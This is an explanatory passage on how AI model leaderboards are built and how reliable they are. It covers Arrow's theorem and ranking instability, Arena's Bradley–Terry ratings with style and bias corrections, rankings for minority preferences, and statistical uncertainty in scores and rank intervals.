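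A buyer who can use only Claude 3 Opus or GPT-3.5 and goes by the table would choose Claude 3 Opus before Llama-2 was added and GPT-3.5 afterwards, even though neither of their two options had changed. They would do better to ignore the overall positions and compare the two models directly on the metrics they care about. Removing a retired model from a table can also reverse the order of two others.

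Counting C has some merit, because it scored between B and A on tests 4 and 5, which suggests that B's lead there was larger than A's lead on the other three. But the number of places between two models is an unreliable guide to the size of a lead, because developers enter whatever they have built and the listed models aren't spread evenly over the range of ability. If a company releases five nearly identical models that score between two others, those two can end up six places apart even though their scores are close.

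### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining ranks avoids every problem of this kind. The theorem applies when there are at least three models and two tests. It shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible pattern of test rankings, however strange.
- Social ordering: the result compares every pair of models and has no cycles.
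- Weak Pareto: a model that beats another on every test ranks above it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two models depends only on how each test orders those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single test that always determines the order, whatever the other tests show.

Pairwise majority violates the social ordering condition, as the Formal Logic results show. Average rank and mean win rate violate the independence condition. A table that ranks models only by their coding scores meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

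Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, proved a stronger version. A rule that keeps every condition except freedom from cycles can produce a cycle through every option, which leaves no ranking. According to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), the usual lesson is to weaken independence and accept that other options will sometimes affect how two compare. Anyone who ranks models by mean win rate has made that choice, even if they don't realize it.

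Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use nothing but ranks, so it doesn't show that every ranking of AI models is arbitrary. If a ranker averages scores on fixed scales, adding a new model leaves the averages of A and B unchanged and so can't reverse their order. This no longer holds if the ranker adjusts each scale to fit the best and worst models listed. Averaging also requires the ranker to decide how much a point on one test is worth on another, which is the problem that ranks were supposed to avoid.

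Universal domain is also a very strong requirement. Tests of AI models tend to agree, so many of the patterns that a rule must handle under the theorem may never occur. Gordienko and colleagues argue that the theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to a real benchmark, whose range of results is limited. The theorem also doesn't indicate how often a rule will fail in practice.

### Varied tests and unstable orders

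Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, tried to measure how serious the problem was. They studied seven benchmarks that average scores ("cardinal") and eleven that use win rates ("ordinal"). The models are long out of date, but the paper is still a standard reference.

They defined diversity as the amount of disagreement between the tests' rankings. For *n* tests and *m* models, add up each model's places over all tests, and let *S* be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Diversity is then

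1 − 12*S*/(*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)).

If three tests put three models in the same order, the totals are 3, 6 and 9, so *S* is 18 and diversity is 0. In the Formal Logic cycle, every total is 6, so *S* is 0 and diversity is 1.

Sensitivity measures how far the overall order can move after a change that Zhang and Hardt considered irrelevant. For win-rate benchmarks, they ranked only the top 20% of models, then searched for the set of lower-ranked models that would disturb that order most when added. For score averages, they replaced some of the correct answers on each test with random ones and searched for the combination of replacements that disturbed the order most. They reported the share of model pairs that switched order, and the largest move by any one model as a fraction of the largest possible move.

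Benchmarks with more varied tests were less stable. Among cardinal benchmarks, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that switched order and 0.77 with the largest move. Among ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt thought these might be lower because they had to estimate missing scores. In more than half of the ordinal benchmarks, adding models could move one of the leaders by at least half the possible distance.

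SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and at most 12% of its pairs switched. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could switch.

These are worst cases, and for the cardinal benchmarks it is debatable whether the changes were irrelevant. Random answers shrink all the gaps between models on a test in the same proportion, so they affect the order just as cutting the test's weight would. Zhang and Hardt allowed up to 99% of a test's answers to be random, and sometimes more, so a test could lose almost all its influence. When at least half the answers on every test stayed intact, the share of switched pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%.

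If every test agrees on an order, neither new weights nor new models can change it, so one end of the trade-off is true by definition. But no benchmark was a clear exception to the trade-off, and all of them fell roughly along a line between an artificial benchmark that repeated one test and another with purely random scores. A ranker who adds a very different test to make a table more comprehensive should therefore expect a less stable order.

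### When majority voting gives a consistent order

*Beyond Arrow* is partly a reply to this pessimism. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible pattern of rankings, so Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns that cause no problems and checked how often they occur. The best known is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side.

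The results for Human Aging, another MMLU subject, are an example. They include two versions of GPT-4, one from June 2023 and one from November 2023.

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Newer GPT-4 | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| Time | GPT-3.5 | Older GPT-4 | Newer GPT-4 |
| Length | Older GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Newer GPT-4 |

Each metric has a different winner, as on Formal Logic, but these models fit on a line in the order newer GPT-4, older GPT-4, GPT-3.5. Three models fit on a line exactly when at least one of them never comes last. Here the older GPT-4 never comes last, so it can go in the middle. On Formal Logic every model comes last once, so no line works.

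Single-peakedness prevents cycles when the number of metrics is odd, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. If each metric's top model is marked on the line, the model at the middle mark is the winner. It beats any model to its left on every metric whose top model is at the middle mark or further right, and those metrics form a majority. The same reasoning applies to models on its right. The model at the middle mark on Human Aging is the older GPT-4, which beats each of the others on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 beats the newer GPT-4 by the same margin, so the full order is older GPT-4, GPT-3.5, newer GPT-4.

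Gordienko and colleagues combined their 83 groups of models with 42 sets of metrics, making 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This share depended on the metrics. Four of the six were versions of accuracy that differed only in how strictly an answer had to match the correct one. The condition held in 411 of the 415 settings that used only accuracy metrics, but in 1,015 of the 3,071 (33%) that included time or length.

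Single-peaked rankings also became rarer as the list of models grew. With three metrics, 93% of the rankings for individual subjects were single-peaked for groups of three models, but only 23% were for the one group of nine. A public table with dozens of models will seldom meet this condition. Pairwise majority can still avoid a cycle when the condition fails. With one accuracy metric plus time and length, only 40% of the rankings were single-peaked, but pairwise majority gave a consistent order for 81%.

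### What a ranker can check before publishing

A ranker who wants to use pairwise majority can compute it and check for cycles. Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing the full order if there are no cycles. If there are, the ranker should check whether one model still beats every other, which is enough for someone who needs only the winner. If no model does, the ranker can publish a shortlist, the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. Readers can choose from the shortlist by whatever matters most to them, such as accuracy.

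They tried this on results for seven older machine-learning algorithms on 80 datasets, comparing accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the 80 was single-peaked. Even so, 40 gave a full order, and another 21 had an algorithm that beat all the rest. Of the remaining 19, 18 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven algorithms.

They also recommend checking whether small changes in the data alter the result. In 92% of the MMLU cases with a consistent order, changing each model's response time by up to 5% could not change the winner, and in 81% it could not change any position.

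For tables based on average rank or mean win rate, the ranker can recompute the order with each model left out in turn and mark any pairs that switch. In the invented example, the ranker would note beside A and B that their order depends on C. A ranker can also measure every model's win rate against a fixed panel of opponents, so that adding new models doesn't affect those already listed. The order would still depend on which models are on the panel, but the ranker would publish that choice and wouldn't change it with each new release.

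## How pairwise votes are turned into a ranking, and whose preferences it shows

Arena ranks models using people's choices between two answers instead of test scores. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million monthly users. No voter ranks all the models, so Arena infers a complete order from these separate comparisons.

### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, then picks one, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's FAQ, votes cast after the names appear don't count, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors choose the two models themselves.

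Arena also discards some votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, a cap on prompts that many people repeat removes about 10% of votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering (under 4%). In September 2025 Arena began dropping votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

The site then computes the models' Bradley–Terry scores, or ratings, from the remaining votes. For two models whose ratings differ by *D* points, the formula is:

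chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

The 10 and the 400 come from the Elo scale and only determine how much a point is worth.

| Rating gap | Chance that voters prefer the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In the AI Index's March 2026 scores, Anthropic was 79 points ahead of DeepSeek, so voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. xAI's one-point lead over Google meant a 50.1% chance that a voter would prefer xAI's model.

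The software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70 points. With more models, the software can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time.

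Some pairs come up much more often than others. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows the site to show new and leading models more often. The site lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes. (Developers can also test unreleased models there under code names, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates.) Uneven numbers of comparisons can distort the ranking. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons.

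Arena corrects for this by weighting votes. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each of its votes gets a tenth of the weight. This widens the error margins, because rarely shown pairs count as much as common ones despite having few votes. Arena sorts the table by rating and shows a "rank spread", its term for a rank interval, beside each position.

When every pair has equal weight, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order by average win rate. So, as with average win rate, adding or removing a third model can reverse the order of two others if voters' choices don't fit the formula.

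### Adjusting for answer style

People may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, even if the other one is more accurate. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang deal with this by adding terms to the rating difference in the formula for how much the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. They estimate the size of each effect from the same votes as the ratings.

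Suppose the length effect is 100 points (an invented figure) and one answer has 600 tokens, or word fragments, while the other has 200. The length difference is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5, so the longer answer starts with a 50-point advantage. Its model has to win more than 57% of such votes to earn a higher rating than its opponent. Because the difference is divided by the combined length, 20 extra tokens matter much more between two short answers than between two long ones.

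When they introduced this correction in August 2024, they found that length mattered far more than formatting. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

Arena now uses the same technique for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. When Arena started counting these votes on May 12, it added a term for each bias to the formula.

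The style correction can remove too much. A mathematics answer that explains each step is longer and often better, and it's impossible to tell from past votes how much of its success came from length alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose randomized trials to address it. Someone who likes long answers with headings may also find the uncorrected table more useful.

### One strength for every voter

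Because each model gets a single rating for all voters and prompts, the table can't show why model A beats model B in 57% of votes. Every voter might find the two almost equally good and choose A slightly more often. Or 57% of voters might always prefer A and the other 43% always prefer B. A could also be better at code and B at poetry. In each case the rating gap is 50 points. A reader who follows the table loses little in the first case, but in the second, 43% of readers get the model they like less.

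Sometimes the votes are inconsistent with the formula. Suppose voters choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each time by 60% to 40%. Under the formula, the first two results imply that A should beat C 69% of the time, so no set of ratings fits all three. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting ratings predict 57% for each of the first two pairs and 63% for A over C.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, has a more striking example, with two electorates that choose among six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of users rank the models *abcdef* and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order, *fedcba*. The second has ten groups of equal size, each with its own order:

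- *abcfde*, *cbdfea*, *cdafbe*, *aebfdc*, *bedfac*
- *adefcb*, *adefbc*, *bcefad*, *bcefda*, *acdfeb*

In both electorates, 60% of users prefer the alphabetically earlier model in each of the 15 pairs, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is *abcdef* for both.

Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In the second electorate, every user finds their favorite, because *a* is the favorite of 50% of users, *b* of 30% and *c* of 20%. In the first, 40% of users would try the three models they like least. Both electorates produce the same pairwise totals, so any rule that uses only those totals must give them the same ranking.

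Haghtalab and colleagues describe this problem using a condition called local stability. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for every model left off it, at most 1/*k* of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The idea is that if a third of users agree on what they want, a list of three should include a model that suits them. In the first electorate, the top three of *a*, *b* and *c* is not locally stable, because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer *f* to all of them.

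A ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all meet the condition. Moving *f* up to second place would make the ranking locally stable in the first electorate, because every user's favorite would then be in the top two.

### Building a ranking that serves more voters

A ranker needs several votes from the same person to know that *f* belongs near the top. In the first electorate, everyone who chooses *f* over *a* also chooses *e* over *b*, while in the second, nobody who chooses *f* over *a* also chooses *e* over *b*. The vote totals are the same in both, but linking each person's votes would reveal the united minority.

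Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that works in rounds. It samples users and has each compare various pairs of models. It then picks models that suit many of these users, sets aside the users who are now well served, and repeats the process with the rest. One version builds lists that double in length, starting with a single model, and ranks the new models from each list below the earlier ones. Another version adds one model per round.

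They proved that, for the first version, the share of users who prefer some omitted model to the whole top *k* is at most about 64/*k*. This bound is very loose. It is below 100% only if *k* is above 64, so it puts no limit on that share for a top ten.

The evidence for the method therefore comes from a simulation. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-rated models from votes that Arena released in July 2025. They created artificial voters in 20 groups, one for each of the largest prompt categories. Each voter's ranking varied randomly around the Bradley–Terry ranking for that category. With small variation, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the condition for the top four and the top five. With moderate variation, it failed only for the top five. Both versions of the new method met the condition for top lists of every length.

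These artificial voters disagreed because the researchers gave each category its own ranking. The experiment shows that Bradley–Terry can leave out sizable groups if real users differ as much as the categories do, but it doesn't show how many real users are badly served. The changes at the top were also small. In a sample run with moderate variation, all three rankings put Gemini 2.5 Pro first and ChatGPT-4o second.

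### How much real voters disagree

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) made a separate ranking for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset, and compared each one with the overall ranking. With Bradley–Terry ratings, Spearman's rho averaged 0.04, which is almost no agreement. With Elo ratings computed from the same votes, it averaged 0.43.

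They suggest that Bradley–Terry may pick up personal preferences that Elo averages away, but noise is a simpler explanation. The active users averaged 59 different prompts each, and the dataset covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared only about six times per person. Elo starts all models at the same rating and in this study moved them by at most 32 points per vote, which limits the effect of a few odd results. Bradley–Terry has no such limit, so it can give an extreme rating to a model that happened to win its only two comparisons.

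The difference between 0.43 and 0.04 can't be due to people's tastes, since the people and votes were the same. Even 0.43 probably understates how much these users agreed with the majority, because noise in a personal ranking usually lowers its correlation with any other ranking. Researchers could separate taste from noise by splitting each person's votes in half and checking whether the two halves give similar rankings.

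Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from the same July 2025 release, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Besides the global ranking, they fitted 388 rankings to votes grouped by language, language family, task and combinations of these.

They count a vote as covered by a ranking if the ranking gave the actual winner at least a certain chance of winning, which appears to be 65% for their main result. The global ranking covered 21% of votes, while five group rankings together covered over 96%, counting any vote that at least one of the five covered. They conclude that voters form a few groups, each fairly consistent, whose preferences conflict, and that language accounts for much of the difference.

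The 96% figure is not good evidence for this, though some of it is plausible. A model can be much better in one language than in another. Grok-4, third in the global ranking, ranked last in votes from conversations in Afro-Asiatic languages such as Arabic and Hausa.

If the 52 models are put in any order with at least 108 points between neighbors, the formula gives the higher model at least a 65% chance in every pair. Every possible vote agrees with either that ranking or its reverse, so the two together cover 100% of votes, even if the voters tossed coins. Five random orders with such wide gaps would cover about 97% of votes, because the chance that all five have a given pair the wrong way round is 1 in 32. Moondra and colleagues chose their five rankings from 389 candidates to cover as many votes as possible and reached 96%.

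At the 65% level, the selection procedure picked the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge. It probably picked them because they had wide gaps and happened to complement each other, rather than because they represent the five main camps among Arena's voters.

Small groups can easily produce wide gaps in ratings. Moondra and colleagues ranked groups with as few as 50 votes, though it takes at least 51 comparisons to connect 52 models. If a model wins all of its few votes, its best-fitting rating has no upper limit. They also judged each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it, which rewards confident predictions that would often be wrong on new votes.

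The global ranking's 21% coverage is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. Only 277 points separated first place from last, so many pairs were less than 108 points apart, and no vote on those pairs could count as covered. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength. If voters split 55 to 45 on a pair, a forecast of 55% is exactly right but covers none of their votes.

The other main evidence is that opposing votes cancel. The paper's abstract gives the share of canceled votes as nearly two-thirds, and its text gives 72.28%. If 60 people vote for A and 40 for B, the 40 votes for B cancel 40 of A's, so 80% cancel. An average split of 64 to 36 is enough to produce 72%. Votes also cancel when two models are nearly equal. With a 50-point rating gap, about 86% would cancel even if every voter had the same 57% chance of choosing the better model.

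Moondra and colleagues also underestimate what a gap means. On May 4, 2026, 50 points separated first place from 50th on Arena, which they equate with a 53% chance that the first-place model wins. The correct figure is 57%, because the formula uses 10 where they use the constant *e*, about 2.72. Their own ratings are on the ordinary scale that this formula assumes. They put 72 points between first and tenth place, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a description of the site's published ranking code, shows a similar gap of 63 points for the same dataset. A 57% preference is still weak, but whether the models are "statistically indistinguishable", as the abstract says, depends on the number of votes.

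Moondra and colleagues also fitted rankings to random groups of votes, and these had much narrower gaps than the language rankings. Dividing the votes therefore doesn't always produce wide gaps. The comparison would also rule out small samples as the cause if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give the random groups' size. Rankings by task alone looked much like the global one, as one would expect if small groups caused the wide gaps, because there were only ten tasks and so those groups were large.

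A fair test would pair each language group with a random group that has the same number of votes, then score both groups' rankings on votes not used to produce either one. Until someone does this, the data suggest that language matters but don't show how much.

### What the alternatives cost

The simplest remedy is to publish separate tables. In November 2025 Arena added a table for expert-level prompts and eight for occupational fields, such as medicine or law and government. Each of these tables has fewer votes to draw on. Only 5.5% of prompts are expert-level, so a model needs about 18,000 votes overall to collect 1,000 from that group. Its error margin on the expert table will be roughly four times as wide as on the main one. Arena says that expert prompts separate models more sharply, which partly offsets the wider margin.

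Dividing the votes more finely soon leaves too few in each table. Splitting the 89,193 decisive votes in the July 2025 data by 116 languages and ten tasks would produce 1,160 tables with an average of 77 votes each, and rare languages would get far fewer. Moondra and colleagues found that rankings for a whole language family were often useful for languages with fewer than 50 votes. For most readers, the sensible choice is the narrowest table that matches their use and still has thousands of votes.

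Rankings can also be specific to a single prompt. As Haghtalab and colleagues describe it, *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the prompt, which avoids choosing categories in advance. But most prompts have few or no votes, so the scores have to come from votes on other prompts, and a reader can't check them by counting votes. This approach also no longer gives one table to publish. Interactive tables, which let readers set their own filters or weights, are a compromise.

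A small portfolio of models is easier to read. Moondra and colleagues looked for portfolios that include, for as many votes as possible, a model with at least an 80% chance of satisfying the voter. By their estimate, the top six models in the global ranking include such a model for 21% of votes, while two other portfolios of six do so for 39% and 61%. These estimates rely on the same group rankings, so they may be much too optimistic. A portfolio also requires users to try several models or learn when to use each one.

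A locally stable ranking is still a single list, but it needs more comparisons from each voter. In sample runs, one version of the method used 39,080 simulated Arena voters with a median of 24 comparisons each, and the other used 74,150 with a median of five. In the dataset that Gârbacea and colleagues studied, only 115 of 13,383 real users had voted 25 times or more. The method also has to choose which pairs each person sees, so Arena could not simply apply it to the votes it already has.

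In such a ranking, a model may be third because it suits people whom the first two don't, even if most voters prefer the model in fourth place. That helps someone who plans to try the top few models, but someone who will use only one would do better with an ordinary ranking based on votes from people like them.

Predicted votes could make all these options easier to carry out. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals on July 30, 2026. AutoEvals rank models using reward models, which are AI systems trained on millions of past votes to predict which answers people will prefer. Arena can use them to rank a new model as soon as it comes out. A reward model that predicts the average voter would hide minority preferences just as a single Bradley–Terry score does, however many votes it generates. To help a minority of users, it would have to learn their preferences separately,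 which again takes enough real votes from them.

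## How certain a position in the table is

A model's position in the table could have been different if the tester had drawn other questions or used other settings, if the model had answered the same questions differently on a second try, or if the grader had marked the answers differently. More data reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions and the variation in answers, but little of the uncertainty from grading and none from the settings.

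### Three leads of four points

In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were four points apart on three tests in the Intelligence Index. That gap is much stronger evidence of a real difference on a test with many questions than on one with few.

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, its score has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is roughly how much the score typically differs from what the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks. On the 132 tasks of FrontierCode, the standard error is about 4.3 points for each model. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 6.1 points here.

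| Test | Tasks | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard error of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 46 | 42 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 59 | 63 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 68 | 64 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 12 points on FrontierCode. Opus leads there by four points, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the lead is weak evidence that Opus is better. Its lead on HLE-Diamond is also four points but is much stronger evidence.

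Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a small test has to meet the usual statistical standards once models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Some people defend small tests by arguing that nobody can guess the answer to a very hard task. Wang accepts this defense for something like a famous open problem, where a single success is convincing.

### Pairing the tasks and repeating them

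The error estimates in the table are too large because they are calculated as if the two models' results were unrelated. Both models took the same tests, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other.

Suppose model A passes 61 of 132 tasks and model B passes 55. A's six-task lead depends only on the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. The standard error of that lead, in tasks, is roughly the square root of the number of such tasks.

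| Tasks on which A and B disagree | Standard error in tasks | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (expected if their results are unrelated) | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

If A's and B's results differed on ten tasks, A must have solved eight of those and B two, and A's six-task lead would be 1.9 standard errors instead of 0.7. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that models with similar totals tend to succeed on the same questions. As a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which is 4.3 points for FrontierCode.

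That figure assumes one attempt per task. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Wang therefore splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into a part from the choice of questions, *D*, and a part from the randomness of the answers, *P*. With *N* questions and *K* attempts at each, the variance of the difference is

(*D* + *P*/*K*)/*N*.

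Repeating the tasks reduces only the error from variation in a model's answers, not the error from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. If it is exactly half, the variance from the answers is four times that from the questions, so three attempts per question reduce the total standard error by about a third. Even unlimited attempts would reduce it by only 55%.

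Artificial Analysis runs each FrontierCode task three times. If the MATH500 split also holds there, the standard error falls from 4.3 points to about 3. A four-point lead is then about 1.4 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than the first calculation suggested but still not statistically significant.

Pairing and repetition work best together. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them. For a significant result, two models have to be 11 points apart with neither technique, 8 points apart with one, and 2 to 4 points apart with both.

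For a fixed number of attempts, new questions reduce the error more than repeats do, because they shrink both the variance between questions and the variance between runs. Testers repeat tasks mainly because realistic coding tasks are expensive to write. Some testers publish error bars that show only how much the score varied between runs. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench for this, because such bars are correct only for a reader who cares about those exact tasks.

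Each test's error carries over into a composite index in proportion to the test's weight. Under the simple assumptions of the first table, the errors from FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, which has only 40 problems, give the difference between Opus's and Astra's totals a standard error of almost two points. Pairing and repeats would roughly halve that to about one point, which is as large as Opus's lead, even before counting the other six tests.

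### The grader

AI models grade many of the answers, and a grader's mistakes don't average out if they consistently favor one model's way of answering. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched three tests to a newer grading model and made some smaller fixes. Most models moved by less than a point on the index, and the same models stayed at the top. But Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which would be enough to pass several models in a part of the table where scores are close together.

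Grading programs can also be wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for checking answers on a science coding test from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow code had been failing. In November, it regraded every model on CritPt after the test's creators improved the grading.

A panel of different graders reduces the risk of favoritism. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for its office-work test, AA-Briefcase, so that no company's model grades all the work. The same judge always marks a given pass-or-fail criterion, so that a change of judge isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

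### From scores to rank intervals

Suppose four entries score 58, 57, 55 and 50, each with a 95% margin of 2 points either way. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between any two is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points, so only differences larger than that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Entry | Score | Clearly better entries | Clearly worse entries | Rank interval |
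|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 57 | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 55 | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 50 | A, B, C | none | 4 |

An entry's best possible position is one more than the number of clearly better entries, and its worst is the total number of entries minus the number of clearly worse ones. B could be anywhere from first to third, because A's one-point lead over B and B's two-point lead over C are both too small to be clear.

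Two entries can be reliably ordered even if their score ranges overlap, though many readers would call them tied. A's range is 56 to 60 and C's is 53 to 57, so the ranges overlap, but the three-point difference between their scores exceeds the 2.83 points needed to separate them. Waiting until the ranges no longer overlap would require a gap of more than 4 points. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the correct criterion for rankings based on votes, treating the order of two models as settled only if the interval for their difference excludes zero.

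Even 2.83 is right only if the errors are independent. Two versions of one model may agree on nearly every question, so a tester can measure the difference between them much more precisely than the difference between either one and a rival model. Wang points out that a single error bar per model therefore can't be right for every pair.

Making many comparisons also produces false differences. A table of 20 entries has 190 pairs, and if all 20 models were equally good, a 5% test would still flag nine or ten pairs on average. Holm's procedure is a common remedy. With the six pairs in the example, the strongest difference has to pass a 0.83% test (5% divided by six), the next a 1% test (5% divided by five), and so on until one fails. D's three deficits all pass. A's lead over C would arise by chance 3.8% of the time between equal models, so it fails its 1.7% test and no longer counts. A, B and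 C then all have the interval 1–3.

The overlap rule would have given the same intervals, but only by coincidence. It doesn't become stricter with more entries, so in a long table it can accept differences that are due to chance.

Another shortcut is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the questions already used, ranks the models on each sample and reports the range of positions. In simulations for Neuhof and Benjamini's *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), bootstrap intervals contained the true position 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% of the time when some were. Intervals built from pairwise tests contained it at least 98% of the time in both cases. The bootstrap does worse with ties because one of two equally good models still leads by chance in the original data, and samples drawn from that data tend to repeat the lead.

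### What a rank interval generalizes to

The width of an interval depends on what the ranker treats as a sample. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, July 2026) showed how large this effect can be. It used the results of 15 older models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 ways of wording the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model.

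The first analysis counted every answer as a separate observation, although 100 wordings of one question are not 100 independent questions. Each rank interval was then one position wide, which made the order look certain, but this calculation covers only the questions, subjects and wordings already in the test.

Next they averaged each model's answers within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample. The scores and order stayed the same, but some intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. When they treated the wordings as the sample instead, the intervals were narrow again, even with only 57 of the 100 wordings. The models' relative performance thus varied much more between subjects than between wordings. The wider, subject-based intervals are the right ones for judging how the models rank on knowledge questions in general.

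Many subjects contributed little to the ranking. In 27 of the 57, at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three. In virology, for example, almost no model was distinguishable from the rest.

A difference can also be certain but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only accuracy differences shown to exceed two percentage points, the intervals overlapped however they defined the sample.

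Intervals that are all reliable at once are wider than an interval that is reliable for just one model. The narrower kind is enough for a reader who already had a particular model in mind. A reader who picks the winner from the table needs the wider kind, because the top entry is more likely than most to have been lucky.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Rankings based on votes can be just as uncertain at the top. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed all the ratings.

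| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (human judges) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, which are older than the datasets in the previous section, two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places. The second-placed version had lost one vote to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and one to Stripedhyena-nous-7b, ranked 45th. Removing those two votes moved it into first place.

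Upsets have a large effect on Bradley–Terry scores. A model rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to win ten times for every loss, so one loss cancels the effect of ten wins.

The result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so there was almost no support in the data for calling either one the best. It doesn't mean that losing two random votes would change the leader. Huang and colleagues searched for a pair that would, and 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs. The result also isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the votes or that the rest of the ranking is wrong.

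Random variation in a close contest is much larger than two votes. If two equally good models met 3,355 times, one would often lead the other by about 50 votes. This suggests that the lead on MT-bench, where changing the winner took 92 removals, was probably real. Huang and colleagues attribute its stability to expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, with GPT-4 ahead of Claude-v1, and a wide gap between the leaders would make any ranking harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues' own analysis found that sensitivity depends on the size of the gap.

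Arena's rank intervals only partly solve the problem. In some of the arenas, the interval-based ranking had a single model in first place, but removing a small share of the votes ended its sole lead.

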